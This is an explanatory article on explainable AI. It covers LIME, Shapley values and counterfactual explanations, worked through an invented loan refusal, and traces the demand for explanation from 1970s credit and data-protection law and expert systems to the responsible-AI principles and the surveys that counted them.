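# Explainable AI as an Ethical Demand: How Calls for Accountability and Trust Became Part of Responsible AI

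## What people ask for when they ask AI to explain itself

Explainable AI, or XAI, is a field of research that aims to show people, in terms they can understand, which factors led an AI system to a particular output and how. The term also refers to a demand by many lawmakers, campaigners and researchers that people be able to learn the reasons when a bank, a hospital or a welfare office uses software to help make a decision about them. Explanations are hard to give for a black-box model, where people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary.

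An invented example of a refused loan shows what an explanation might contain. A lender's model gives an applicant a 46% chance of repaying, and the lender turns her down because its threshold is 50%. For simplicity, the model uses only two facts about her, an income of £24,000 a year and one missed credit-card payment, though a real model would use many more. The literature calls her the decision subject, the person the decision is about, as distinct from the loan officer who uses the system. She asks why she was refused.

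### Three ways to explain the refusal

One possible answer is a local approximation, a simple formula that mimics the complicated model for people much like her. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The software never looks inside the lender's model. It varies the applicant's details to create a large number of imaginary applicants, runs each of them through the model and records the scores. Then it fits a simple formula to those scores, giving most weight to the imaginary applicants who most resemble the real one. Written out, the explanation for a case x is the formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

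L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's model and πₓ measures how close each imaginary applicant is to the real one. L measures how far g's scores are from f's in that neighbourhood, and Ω penalises complexity, such as the number of factors g uses. For the refused applicant, g might add about 1 percentage point to the score for each extra £1,000 of income and subtract about 11 for the missed payment. Those figures hold only for people similar to her. For someone on £90,000, another thousand might add nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues state that a factor can matter locally without mattering globally, or the reverse.

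A Shapley-value attribution starts instead with the average applicant. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it is a rule for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models under the name SHAP. If the average score across all applicants is 60%, that is the lender's best guess about someone it knows nothing about. The method then adds facts about the refused applicant one at a time and tracks how the expected score changes. Her income alone lowers it to 56%, her missed payment alone to 54%, and the two together to 46%. How much each fact seems to lower her score depends on which is added first, so the method averages over the possible orders.

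| Order | Effect of income | Effect of missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60% to 56%: −4 | 56% to 46%: −10 |
| Missed payment first | 54% to 46%: −8 | 60% to 54%: −6 |
| Average | −6 | −8 |

The explanation she would get is that her income cost her 6 points and her missed payment 8, which together account for the whole distance from 60% to 46%. For a model with n facts, the credit that goes to fact i is

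φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other facts, v(S) is the expected score for someone who knows only the facts in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those facts come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each fact a number and add the numbers up, only this one has three properties at once. The numbers sum to the model's actual output. A fact that is absent from the input gets no credit. And if the model changes so that a fact contributes more, whatever the other facts are, its credit does not fall. The price is computation: each added fact doubles the number of sets, so in practice the software estimates the values.

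The missed payment lowers the applicant's score by 11 points according to LIME, the first method, and by 8 according to the second. Both figures are correct, because LIME compares her with someone almost identical who paid on time, while the second method calculates the payment's share of the gap between her score and the average applicant's. An applicant could easily misread either number without being told which comparison it was based on.

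The refused loan applicant may want a counterfactual explanation rather than numbers. This kind of explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, with Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as the form best suited to people affected by decisions. The applicant might be told that she would have got the loan if her income had been £28,000 instead of £24,000 and everything else had been the same. The software finds such explanations by searching for the smallest change to the inputs that raises the score above the threshold. There is usually more than one. Without the missed payment, for example, she would have scored 57% and also passed.

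These two statements are useful to her in different ways. Earning £4,000 more is a route to recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. She cannot undo the missed payment, but if the credit bureau recorded it in error, she can use the statement to dispute it. This is an example of contestability, the ability to challenge a past decision as wrong and have it reversed. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to serve both purposes and to help people understand decisions. They accept that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report, since some facts about a person are hard or impossible to change. The assumption that everything else stays the same may also fail. A person who moves to a better-paid job also shortens her time with her employer, so she might still be refused if the model counts both.

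All of these answers describe the model, so they do not establish whether a missed credit-card payment makes a person less likely to repay a loan. The model may have learned a pattern that does not hold for a particular applicant, or that no longer holds for anyone.

### Reading a model and explaining one

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals are usually post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method explains a black-box model's output afterwards. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to follow directly. The lender could have used a printed scorecard that starts everyone at a fixed number of points, adds some for each band of income and subtracts some for each missed payment. A loan officer could redo the sum by hand in front of the applicant. Lundberg and Lee, who designed their own method for complicated models, grant that the best explanation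 of a simple model is the model itself.

Even a model with a simple form can be hard to understand, though. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in a formula with hundreds or thousands of weighted factors, even when every weight is visible, and that a specialist and a layperson will differ over what counts as readable. A scorecard that the lender's staff can read easily is also a black box to the applicant if the lender keeps it secret.

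Interpretable models and post-hoc methods differ in faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Faithfulness is hardly a concern with an interpretable model, but it always is with a post-hoc method. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box in every respect would be the model itself, and the black box would be unnecessary, so a post-hoc explanation has to leave something out. Researchers disagree about how much that matters in practice.

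### Three questions, and some that no method answers

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, looked at what American law expects when it makes a human decision-maker explain a decision. They found great variety in when the law demands an explanation and much less in what the explanation has to contain. It should answer at least one of these questions:

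1. What were the main factors in the decision?
2. Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
3. Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

Shapley values and LIME address question 1, and a counterfactual addresses question 2. Question 3 is harder. Suppose the applicant's neighbour also earns £24,000, also missed one payment, and got the loan. A model that uses only those two facts gives both of them 46%, so even a faithful analysis of the model can't explain why only the neighbour got the loan. A loan officer may have overruled the score, or the lender may have changed its threshold between the two applications. These methods also can't explain the threshold itself, because someone at the lender chose 50% over 45%, and only a person can say why. Explaining a model's output is therefore only part, and sometimes a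 small part, of explaining a decision.

Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, observe that the research literature uses "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably, while the European Union's AI Act uses "transparency" for a wide range of things, including technical documentation. Transparency is best kept for the wider idea of openness about a system, including its existence, purpose, data, design and performance. A lender could publish its model's error rates and a description of its training data without telling an applicant why it refused her. It could also give her a clear reason for the refusal without revealing that the model wrongly turns down one good customer in five. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, has separate entries for "explainability" and "transparency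 and auditability" in a list reproduced in *A View from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Accountability is a relationship between people or institutions. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, gives the standard definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. Bovens says "consequences" where others say "sanctions" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen in many countries, have no formal power to punish. He also says transparency is not the same as accountability, since an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it.

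By this test, a loan refusal letter with perfectly computed Shapley values makes nobody accountable if the applicant has no one to appeal to. The lender can be held accountable if she can take the letter to an ombudsman with the power to summon the lender, ask why one missed payment weighs so much, and press for a new decision. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports the view of scholars who apply Bovens to algorithms that transparency and explainability are necessary for accountability but do not constitute it. The actor in the relationship has to be the lender or the firm that built the model, because AI systems lack the legal personhood an actor needs, as Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues note in *Follow the Norm* (2026).

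Two labels, "responsible AI" and "FATE", now cover these ideas. Companies, governments and researchers use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for making AI fair, safe, accountable and explainable. A structured literature review, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that writers use it interchangeably with "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI", and included explainability in its own definition. FATE, which stands for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, is the research agenda that grew up around automated decisions in the 2010s. According to Columbia University's *FATES Elaborated*, the first three letters come from a series of machine-learning workshops that began in 2014, and a Microsoft Research group in New York added the E.

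### Who is asking

People other than the applicant might also want the lender's model explained. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the audiences for explanations by what they know and what they are trying to do, and these groups apply easily to the loan example.

A decision subject who has been refused a loan usually knows little about lending or machine learning. She wants to understand the refusal, contest it if it is wrong, and find out what would get her approved.

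The professional user, here the loan officer, knows lending well and has to decide whether to accept the score. The officer needs warranted trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is, and should avoid overreliance, which is accepting the system's output when it is wrong. Anyone who uses a model's output to make a decision is in the same position. For example, Hummel and colleagues studied a tool that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, for the coordinators who must choose whom to move to another ward when beds run out.

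Developers want explanations that help them find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism and got 94% of its test cases right. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. A developer learns from this that the training data are bad, but someone whose post was misclassified would learn very little.

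The regulator or auditor wants to know whether the lender is treating its applicants as a group lawfully. An explanation of the decision about one applicant is weak evidence of that, because a pattern of unfair refusals may show up only across thousands of cases. Auditors therefore also need explanations of how the model behaves in general, which researchers call global explanations, as well as local explanations of single outputs.

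One person can hold more than one of these roles, and the lender is another party, with legal duties to meet and often trade secrets to protect. Still, different roles call for different explanations. Dhar and colleagues judge LIME and SHAP best suited to developers and auditors, and recommend counterfactuals for decision subjects, so a lender that forwards its engineers' SHAP chart to a refused customer has probably sent her the wrong document. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describing a field whose researchers pursue incompatible goals under one name. Some seek users' trust, some better debugging, and some the satisfaction of regulators. "Incompatible" may be too strong for the loan, where one analysis of the model could supply material for all four audiences. But someone would have to write it up separately for each, and the applicant's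 version would also have to include information that no analysis of the model can provide, such as whom to contact if the missed payment was not hers.

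## How the demand for explanation arose, from the 1970s to 2016

In the 1970s engineers began building programs that could explain their advice, and later that decade US law began requiring lenders to give refused applicants their reasons. In the 2010s a third group, mostly academics, began to criticise companies and governments for scoring people in secret. Lawmakers, engineers and critics worked largely apart, and they wanted explanations given to different people. Histories of explainable AI often start later, in 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme of that name.

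### Why American lenders had to give reasons

Congress first regulated credit reporting in 1970, with the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act gave consumers access to the files that credit bureaus kept on them and a way to dispute errors. Selbst and Barocas (2018) note in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that the Act did not at first address how lenders made decisions. Legislators were instead worried about the new practice of collecting personal information in bulk.

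In 1974 Congress turned to the credit decisions themselves and passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which banned discrimination by sex or marital status. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and from March 1977 gave refused applicants the right to a statement of reasons. A lender could either send the statement automatically or tell applicants that they had 60 days to request it, then provide it within 30 days of a request. The statement had to give "the specific reasons" for the refusal. A private lender that ignored the rule risked paying the applicant's losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

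Congress considered statistical scoring from the start. The same amendments allow lenders to use an "empirically derived credit system" that includes age, as long as the system is statistically sound and does not treat old age as a negative factor.

Selbst and Barocas quote a 1976 Senate report that gives two arguments for requiring lenders to explain their decisions. The first was that an applicant who learned that she had moved to the area too recently, or already owed too much, would know where her credit was weak. The second was that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they knew they would have to explain themselves. American civil rights law already imposed a similar duty on employers. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court held that an employer facing a plausible claim of discrimination must offer a legitimate reason for its decision, which the worker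 may then try to show was a pretext.

The Federal Reserve (1976), which had to write the detailed rules, called the statement of reasons "an explanation" in its draft. Its Regulation B requires a lender to name the facts that counted most, not merely to reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender need not describe the rules it used to weigh those facts.

In 1980, the legal scholar Winnie Taylor showed how this could go wrong. Selbst and Barocas describe a real scoring system she examined, which gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 if they had lived there for six to seventeen months, and 27 if they had lived there for between a year and a half and about three and a half years. Applicants could not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Suppose a lender using this system refused someone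 after two years at her address and gave her length of residence as the reason. The reason would be true, but she would probably conclude that she should stay where she was, even though she would have scored 12 points more when she had just moved in. The lender could correct that impression only by sending her the whole table, along with a similar table for every other factor.

Taylor also imagined a much simpler system that adds up points for eight facts, such as the applicant's occupation and whether he owns or rents his home. An applicant who falls one point short could have passed by scoring higher on any one of them. Each is equally the main reason for the refusal, so the lender has no principled way to choose which to report. The counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed 37 years later raise the same problem.

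### A French right to contest the reasoning

In France the demand began with a scandal over government files. Early in 1974 the press revealed SAFARI, a plan to connect the state's records on each citizen through a single identification number. The prime minister barred officials from linking any more files without his permission, and the president appointed a commission to propose safeguards. The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found few abuses but expected more as computer use spread.

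In its report, the commission addressed people's ability to dispute the "truths" that come out of computers. It held that an organisation's switch to computers must never reduce a person's chances of learning and challenging the data and processes behind a result used against her, and should if anything increase them. Computer specialists objected that programs were too numerous and changed too often for anyone to keep a record of them all. The commission answered that programs were reasoning in another form, and that this reasoning should be archived wherever the programs had appreciable consequences.

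The commission was also concerned about officials who used computer models, which planners were already applying to city transport and river basins. An official who could not analyse a model could challenge the specialists who had built it only with common sense. Power would then pass to the specialists, who would be abusing it if they had secretly biased the model towards a result they favoured. The commission wanted to oblige them to disclose their data, their sources and every step of reasoning behind the program. It also wanted officials who relied on such models in decisions affecting people's liberties to say so and answer questions from independent experts.

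Parliament did not adopt all of this, but it did create an individual right. The final text, the *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), passed the Senate on 21 December 1977 and became law the following month. Article 3 gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when the results are used against them. Article 2 forbids courts to base any judgement of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Public bodies and companies may use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for such a decision.

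The French right was wider than the American one. It applied to every sector, covered the reasoning as well as the facts, and included the power to contest. The law also set up a national commission that could inspect computer systems on site and receive complaints, which gave citizens the kind of forum that Bovens considers essential to accountability. But the law was much more precise about data than about reasoning. Its chapter on access requires organisations to provide a person's data in plain language and, in most disputes, to prove that the data are right, but it has no comparable procedure for obtaining or disputing the reasoning.

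French legislators were mostly thinking about the future. Djeffal (2020) reports in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* that they had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decision-makers would avoid responsibility by deferring to computers. They accepted that human decision-makers make mistakes too. Parliament extended the government's draft, which had covered only courts and public administration, to private companies.

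### The "logic involved" in European law

Few countries copied the French rules until the European Community took up the subject in the 1990s. Djeffal compares successive drafts of the Community's data protection law and finds close links to the French text. In 1992, for instance, the European Parliament proposed a right to be informed of and to challenge "the information and arguments used" in automated processing with a harmful outcome, which is almost exactly the right in Article 3 of the French law.

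The final version, *Directive 95/46/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1995), is weaker. Article 12 gives people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in the automatic processing of their data, at least where the processing leads to a fully automated decision, but it no longer includes a right to challenge that logic. Article 15 also gives them a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of a person, with exceptions for some contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Some of these exceptions require safeguards, such as letting the person give their point of view. Under the preamble, the right to know the logic must not harm trade secrets or software copyright, but an organisation may not refuse all information on that ground.

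The clause was nevertheless demanding. In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) argued that an organisation cannot tell people the logic of a system it does not understand itself, and that it would at least have to document which categories of data the system used and what part each played in the decision. Strictly applied, this would have been a problem for anyone making such decisions with a model that nobody could understand. At the time, however, Bygrave thought that fully automated decisions of the kind the Directive covered were still far from widespread. Selbst and Barocas write that the European rules on such decisions were a neglected part of data protection law for more than two decades.

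The European Commission, quoted by Bygrave, worried that sophisticated software, "and even expert systems", would produce results that looked objective and indisputable. It feared that a human decision-maker might then give these results too much weight and abandon his responsibility. The engineers who built expert systems had been working on a version of this problem since the 1970s.

### Programs that explained their advice

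An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists to the facts of a case. The best-known early example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious bacterial infections. One of its several hundred rules was that if an organism is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and does not hold a particular laboratory stain, there is suggestive evidence that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. MYCIN worked backwards from the conclusions it was testing and prompted the doctor for the facts its rules required.

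Doctors could interrupt the program with two commands, WHY and HOW. If a doctor typed WHY in response to a question, the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply and the conclusion that rule might support. Typing WHY again showed the purpose of that conclusion, one level higher in the chain of reasoning. HOW showed which rules had led the program to a conclusion it had already reached. Because the program displayed the rules it had used, these answers were faithful to its reasoning in a way that post-hoc methods such as LIME cannot guarantee.

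In a survey that Randy Teach and Shortliffe published in 1981, physicians rated the ability to explain advice as the most important feature of a computer consultant, above never making a wrong diagnosis. This makes sense because doctors remain responsible for their patients, and seeing the grounds for a recommendation gives them some chance of catching the wrong ones. The explanations were meant for professionals who could judge them, not for patients.

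William Clancey found a gap in MYCIN's explanations when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students. One rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The program could show students the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug discolours developing teeth. The people who wrote the rule knew this but had not entered it into the system. The size of expert systems was another difficulty. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, note that these systems became too complex for users to understand easily, even though people had written their rules by hand.

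William Swartout and his colleagues tried to fill the gap that Clancey had found. In their Explainable Expert Systems framework, described in 1991, developers first wrote down facts about the subject and general strategies for solving problems in it. Software then derived the working program from these and recorded each step. The finished system could use this record to explain why it had followed a certain rule, as well as which rule it was.

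Other computer scientists approached the matter through design. In a short history of the subject, Mihály Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute SZTAKI, describes a 1986 book in which Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores looked for scientific principles to replace vague terms such as "user-friendly" and "self-explaining". They concluded that a system should reflect how its users already picture their own field.

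### Why interest faded

By the early 1990s expert systems were going out of fashion. They were expensive to maintain and, according to Beaudouin and colleagues, handled large amounts of real-world data poorly. Most research on explanation had been about expert systems, so it declined too. AI research gradually moved towards machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, and researchers judged their models mainly by how often the predictions were right.

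Machine learning also made systems harder to explain. Héder observes that the builders of older systems knew they could always look inside and see how they worked. Anyone with access to a machine-learned model can inspect every number in it, but people don't understand why those numbers produce a particular result. A few researchers saw early that this would matter. Beaudouin and colleagues cite Gerald Peterson, who wrote in 1993 that nobody would use neural networks in critical applications without being convinced that they were reliable, and that this would require understanding their inner workings. Beaudouin and colleagues also believe that the difficulty of explaining neural networks contributed to past declines in machine-learning research.

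The phrase "explainable AI" comes from this quiet period, and historians of the field usually trace it to a 2004 paper by Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso about Full Spectrum Command, a game for training US Army officers. After an exercise, the trainee could ask any of the simulated soldiers what he had been doing and why. Programmers had written the soldiers' behaviour by hand, so the system had more in common with MYCIN than with today's methods for explaining machine-learned models.

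### The critics of secret scores

Scholars who wrote about automated decisions in the 2010s started with the people those decisions affected. In *The Scored Society* (2014), the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale argued that people should have something like due process when a company scores them. One of their proposals was to let consumers see how hypothetical changes to their credit histories would affect their scores. Pasquale extended the criticism to search engines and finance in *The Black Box Society* (2015). He mainly criticized secrecy, especially the use of trade-secret law to protect scoring methods from scrutiny.

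Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, pointed out in 2016 that secrecy is only one reason an algorithm may be opaque. Most people also cannot read computer code, and some machine-learning models work on such a scale, and in a way so unlike human reasoning, that even specialists with full access cannot follow them. Selbst and Barocas added to her list a problem they call nonintuitiveness. Suppose a lender publishes a short scorecard that takes off five points for applying on a Tuesday. The rule is easy to understand, but nobody can tell whether it is reasonable. Clancey's students had a similar problem with the rule about tetracycline, but a doctor could have told them the reason for it, whereas there may be nobody who knows the reason for a pattern that software has found in data.

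Each kind of opacity calls for a different remedy. A court can end secrecy by ordering a company to disclose its model, and an expert can interpret the code for people who cannot read it. Neither remedy works when a model is too complex for the expert to understand. Selbst and Barocas argue that if the rules are clear but strange, people need to know how and why the developers built the model as they did, which they cannot learn from a description of the model.

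Some machine-learning researchers were becoming uneasy about the same systems. In December 2014 Barocas and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML, at one of the field's main conferences. In 2016 Diakopoulos, Friedler and eleven colleagues set out what this community wanted in a short statement, *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, addressed to developers and product managers. Eleven of the thirteen came from universities and colleges, and the other two from Google and Microsoft Research.

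Its premise is that a human is always ultimately responsible, so "The algorithm did it" is no excuse. It sets out five principles, which the group considered equally important. Responsibility means giving people a route to redress and naming someone inside the organisation who must deal with problems in good time. Developers should also record sources of error and uncertainty (accuracy), let outsiders probe the system, for example through terms of service that permit independent testing (auditability), and compare error rates between groups (fairness). Explainability means that an organisation should be able to explain its decisions, and the data behind them, to users and others in non-technical language.

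Developers are supposed to work through three questions about explainability. They should ask who their users and stakeholders are, how much of the system they can explain to these people, and how much they can disclose about where the data came from. Diakopoulos and colleagues then suggest some first steps:

- Plan how to explain decisions to users and to the people the decisions are about. In some cases this may mean generating an explanation automatically for every decision.
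- Let people see the data held about them and give them a way to change it.
- If the system uses machine learning, consider whether a directly interpretable model would do.
- Describe how, when and why the training data were collected and sampled.
- Describe how and when the system collects or infers the data it uses about an individual.
- Disclose the sources of all data, as much as possible about their contents, and how they were cleaned.

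Four of these six steps are about data, and the steps mostly call for transparency in the broad sense rather than explanations of particular decisions. Congress had gone further on individual decisions in 1976 by requiring lenders to give refused borrowers specific reasons, whereas under the principles an explanation for each decision "may be appropriate". Developers are also free to answer "very little" when asked how much they can explain. The group did propose that developers write down their answers in a social impact statement, revise it at least three times and publish it when the system is launched. But the scheme was voluntary, and the group had deliberately left some terms vague so that the principles would apply widely.

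The principles' other demands were more ambitious than their demand for explanation. They called for an organisation to take separate responsibility for its model's errors, for unfairness between groups and for redress.

### The revival of 2016

Beaudouin and colleagues give three reasons why research on explanation revived in 2016. Researchers in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, needed tools to explain what their networks produced. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which drew new attention to explanation as a legal right. Industrial companies also realised that they would need explanations to build AI into safety-critical systems. However, the GDPR's right to information about "the logic involved" had existed in slightly different words since 1995, and the law had changed less since then than the technology it might now apply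 to.

DARPA's programme was part of this revival, and the agency's own contractors acknowledged earlier work in the field. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review written for the programme and co-authored by Clancey, refers to a "first generation" of explainable systems in the 1970s and 1980s. It describes them as largely meant to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. Swartout's team had also developed Explainable Expert Systems as part of an earlier DARPA programme.

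The usual starting date of 2016 marks a narrower change. The 2016 programme concentrated on deep networks and other machine learning, which the first generation had hardly touched, and it helped to make "XAI" the standard name for the research. Its explanations were mainly for users, as MYCIN's had been. But engineers had started to borrow reasons for the work from critics and lawmakers. When Mueller and colleagues set out why the subject mattered, they mentioned public concern about a "black box society" and a European "right to an explanation".

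## How explanation became a principle of Responsible AI

After 2016, companies, governments and professional bodies began publishing lists of AI principles in large numbers, and most of the lists included transparency or explanation. Few had legal force. An American who never received the reasons for a refused loan could sue the lender under the 1976 law, but she usually had no remedy against a company that failed to follow its own AI principles. The lists did change expectations, and by the early 2020s few organisations published AI principles that left out transparency.

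### Two statements by computer scientists

In 2017 the US and European policy councils of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists, issued seven principles for algorithmic transparency and accountability. Matthews, in *Patterns and Anti-Patterns, Principles and Pitfalls*, lists them as awareness of possible bias, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. The explanation principle only encourages institutions to explain the procedure their algorithm follows and the particular decisions it makes. The accountability principle is firmer, stating that institutions should answer for their algorithms' decisions even if nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reached them.

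Matthews gives E-Verify as an example of a system where a very simple kind of openness would have helped. Employers use this US government system, which is not based on AI, to check whether someone may legally work. Legal workers lost roughly 130,000 jobs through its errors between 2006 and 2016, often because employers gave people no chance to correct a provisional result. Matthews considers letting people inspect and correct the data about themselves one important level of explainability.

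Five years later, *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) set out nine principles for the ACM. "Responsible" had replaced "transparency and accountability" in the title, and the first principle now concerned whether to build a system at all. Projects with no clear scientific basis, such as software that infers personality from faces, should not go ahead even if their makers explain them well.

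The entry on explanation had become "interpretability and explainability", the ACM's terms for explaining an algorithm's general procedure and its specific decisions, respectively. The ACM still encouraged managers to provide either but did not require it. Baeza-Yates and Matthews added warnings that the 2017 principle had lacked. They distinguished explanations from after-the-fact rationalisations that do not reflect how the system reached its conclusion. They also thought a wrong explanation could be worse than none, for instance in health care, where one symptom may point to many illnesses. They warned organisations against using transparency to legitimise a system or to pass responsibility to someone else. The sentence on accountability was almost unchanged, so accountability does not depend on explanation in either list.

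### A fifth principle

AI4People, a group of European scholars chaired by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, gave explanation a larger role in the ethical framework it published in 2018. The group compared six earlier documents that contained 47 principles. Most of these fitted under the four principles that doctors and ethicists have used since the 1970s: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. AI4People added a fifth, which it called explicability.

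Explicability combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). Floridi and his colleagues argued that the other four principles need both. People cannot tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it is doing. They cannot sensibly choose whether to hand a decision to it unless they know how it would decide. Justice also requires someone to answer for a bad outcome.

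Medical ethics had not needed a fifth principle because it treats a doctor's duty to explain as part of respecting the patient's autonomy. Patients have to understand a treatment to consent to it. Floridi and his colleagues thought AI was different because its workings are often invisible or unintelligible to all but a few experts. Their fifth principle, however, combines accountability and intelligibility, which are rather different. A lender could name the director responsible for its model and still be unable to explain why the model refused an applicant.

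The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, of which Floridi was also a member, adopted the term "explicability" in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019. The group left out beneficence as a separate principle and kept four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It also made accountability a separate requirement, which brought explicability closer to the ordinary sense of explanation. Under the guidelines, organisations should be open about what their systems are for and can do, and should explain decisions, as far as possible, to the people affected. The group reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without this information.

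The guidelines then make an exception for black-box models. For these, an organisation may need to offer other measures, such as records that let others trace and audit the system's decisions. How much it must do depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be. This is realistic, but hard to reconcile with the group's reason for explicability. Someone refused a loan by a black-box model needs to contest the decision as much as anyone else. An audit trail helps her only if somebody reads it on her behalf.

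In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted principles that gave "transparency and explainability" a heading of their own. The G20 governments endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. Under that heading, those who build or run AI systems should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art". The information should serve four purposes:

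- to give people a general understanding of AI systems
- to make them aware when they are dealing with one, including at work
- to enable those affected to understand the outcome
- to enable those harmed to challenge it, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it.

The last of these is close to the French right of 1978 to contest automated reasoning, except that it binds nobody.

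### Counting the documents

*Artificial Intelligence: The Global Landscape of Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) identified 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84, but transparency was the most common, appearing in 73.

Jobin and colleagues counted 73 documents under transparency, a category that covered explainability, explicability, interpretability and understandability, but also communication, disclosure and "showing". A document could therefore be counted if it promised only to disclose how a company used data, without asking that AI explain its decisions. The ability to challenge decisions and obtain redress came under justice and fairness, and accountability came under responsibility. Because these categories were counted separately, the totals do not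 show how many documents linked explanations to a way of using them, such as challenging a decision.

The documents also differed over what transparency was for. Most presented it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, while some mentioned legal reasons or trust, and a few mentioned democracy. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from companies. This pattern gives some support to critics, cited by Jobin and colleagues, who suspect companies of using principles to turn social problems into technical ones.

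Later surveys grouped the ideas differently. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2020 Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard examined 36 prominent documents and found a theme they called transparency and explainability in 94% of them. The theme covered demands for explanations, open-source code and notice that AI is in use. Corrêa's team then reviewed 200 documents in six languages. Its ten researchers first treated auditability as a separate principle and later merged it with transparency and explainability.

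| Survey | Documents | Share that included the principle | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | Transparency in any form, from explainability to disclosure |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94% | Transparency and explainability (explainability alone: 78%) |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | About 80% | Transparency, explainability and auditability |

These three findings are not independent, because the samples overlap and come mostly from North America and Europe. Jobin and colleagues found no document issued by an African or South American country on its own. A report for the Council of Europe (2020), which covered 116 documents, found growing agreement on transparency but sharp disagreement over what organisations should do in practice. Explainability is less widespread when researchers count it separately. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*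 (2022) reports transparency as the most frequent principle in eight Asian countries and territories, but lists explainability in only four of them: South Korea, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

### From one principle to the foundation

Researchers who built explanation methods soon used these lists. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) reviews about 400 contributions to the technical field and includes a long section on Responsible AI, which it defines as a method for using AI in real organisations "with fairness, model explainability and accountability at its core". As evidence that explainable AI matters to Responsible AI, it cites an early version of the Harvard survey, in which 28 of the 32 documents included explainability and 26 of those 28 also dealt with fairness.

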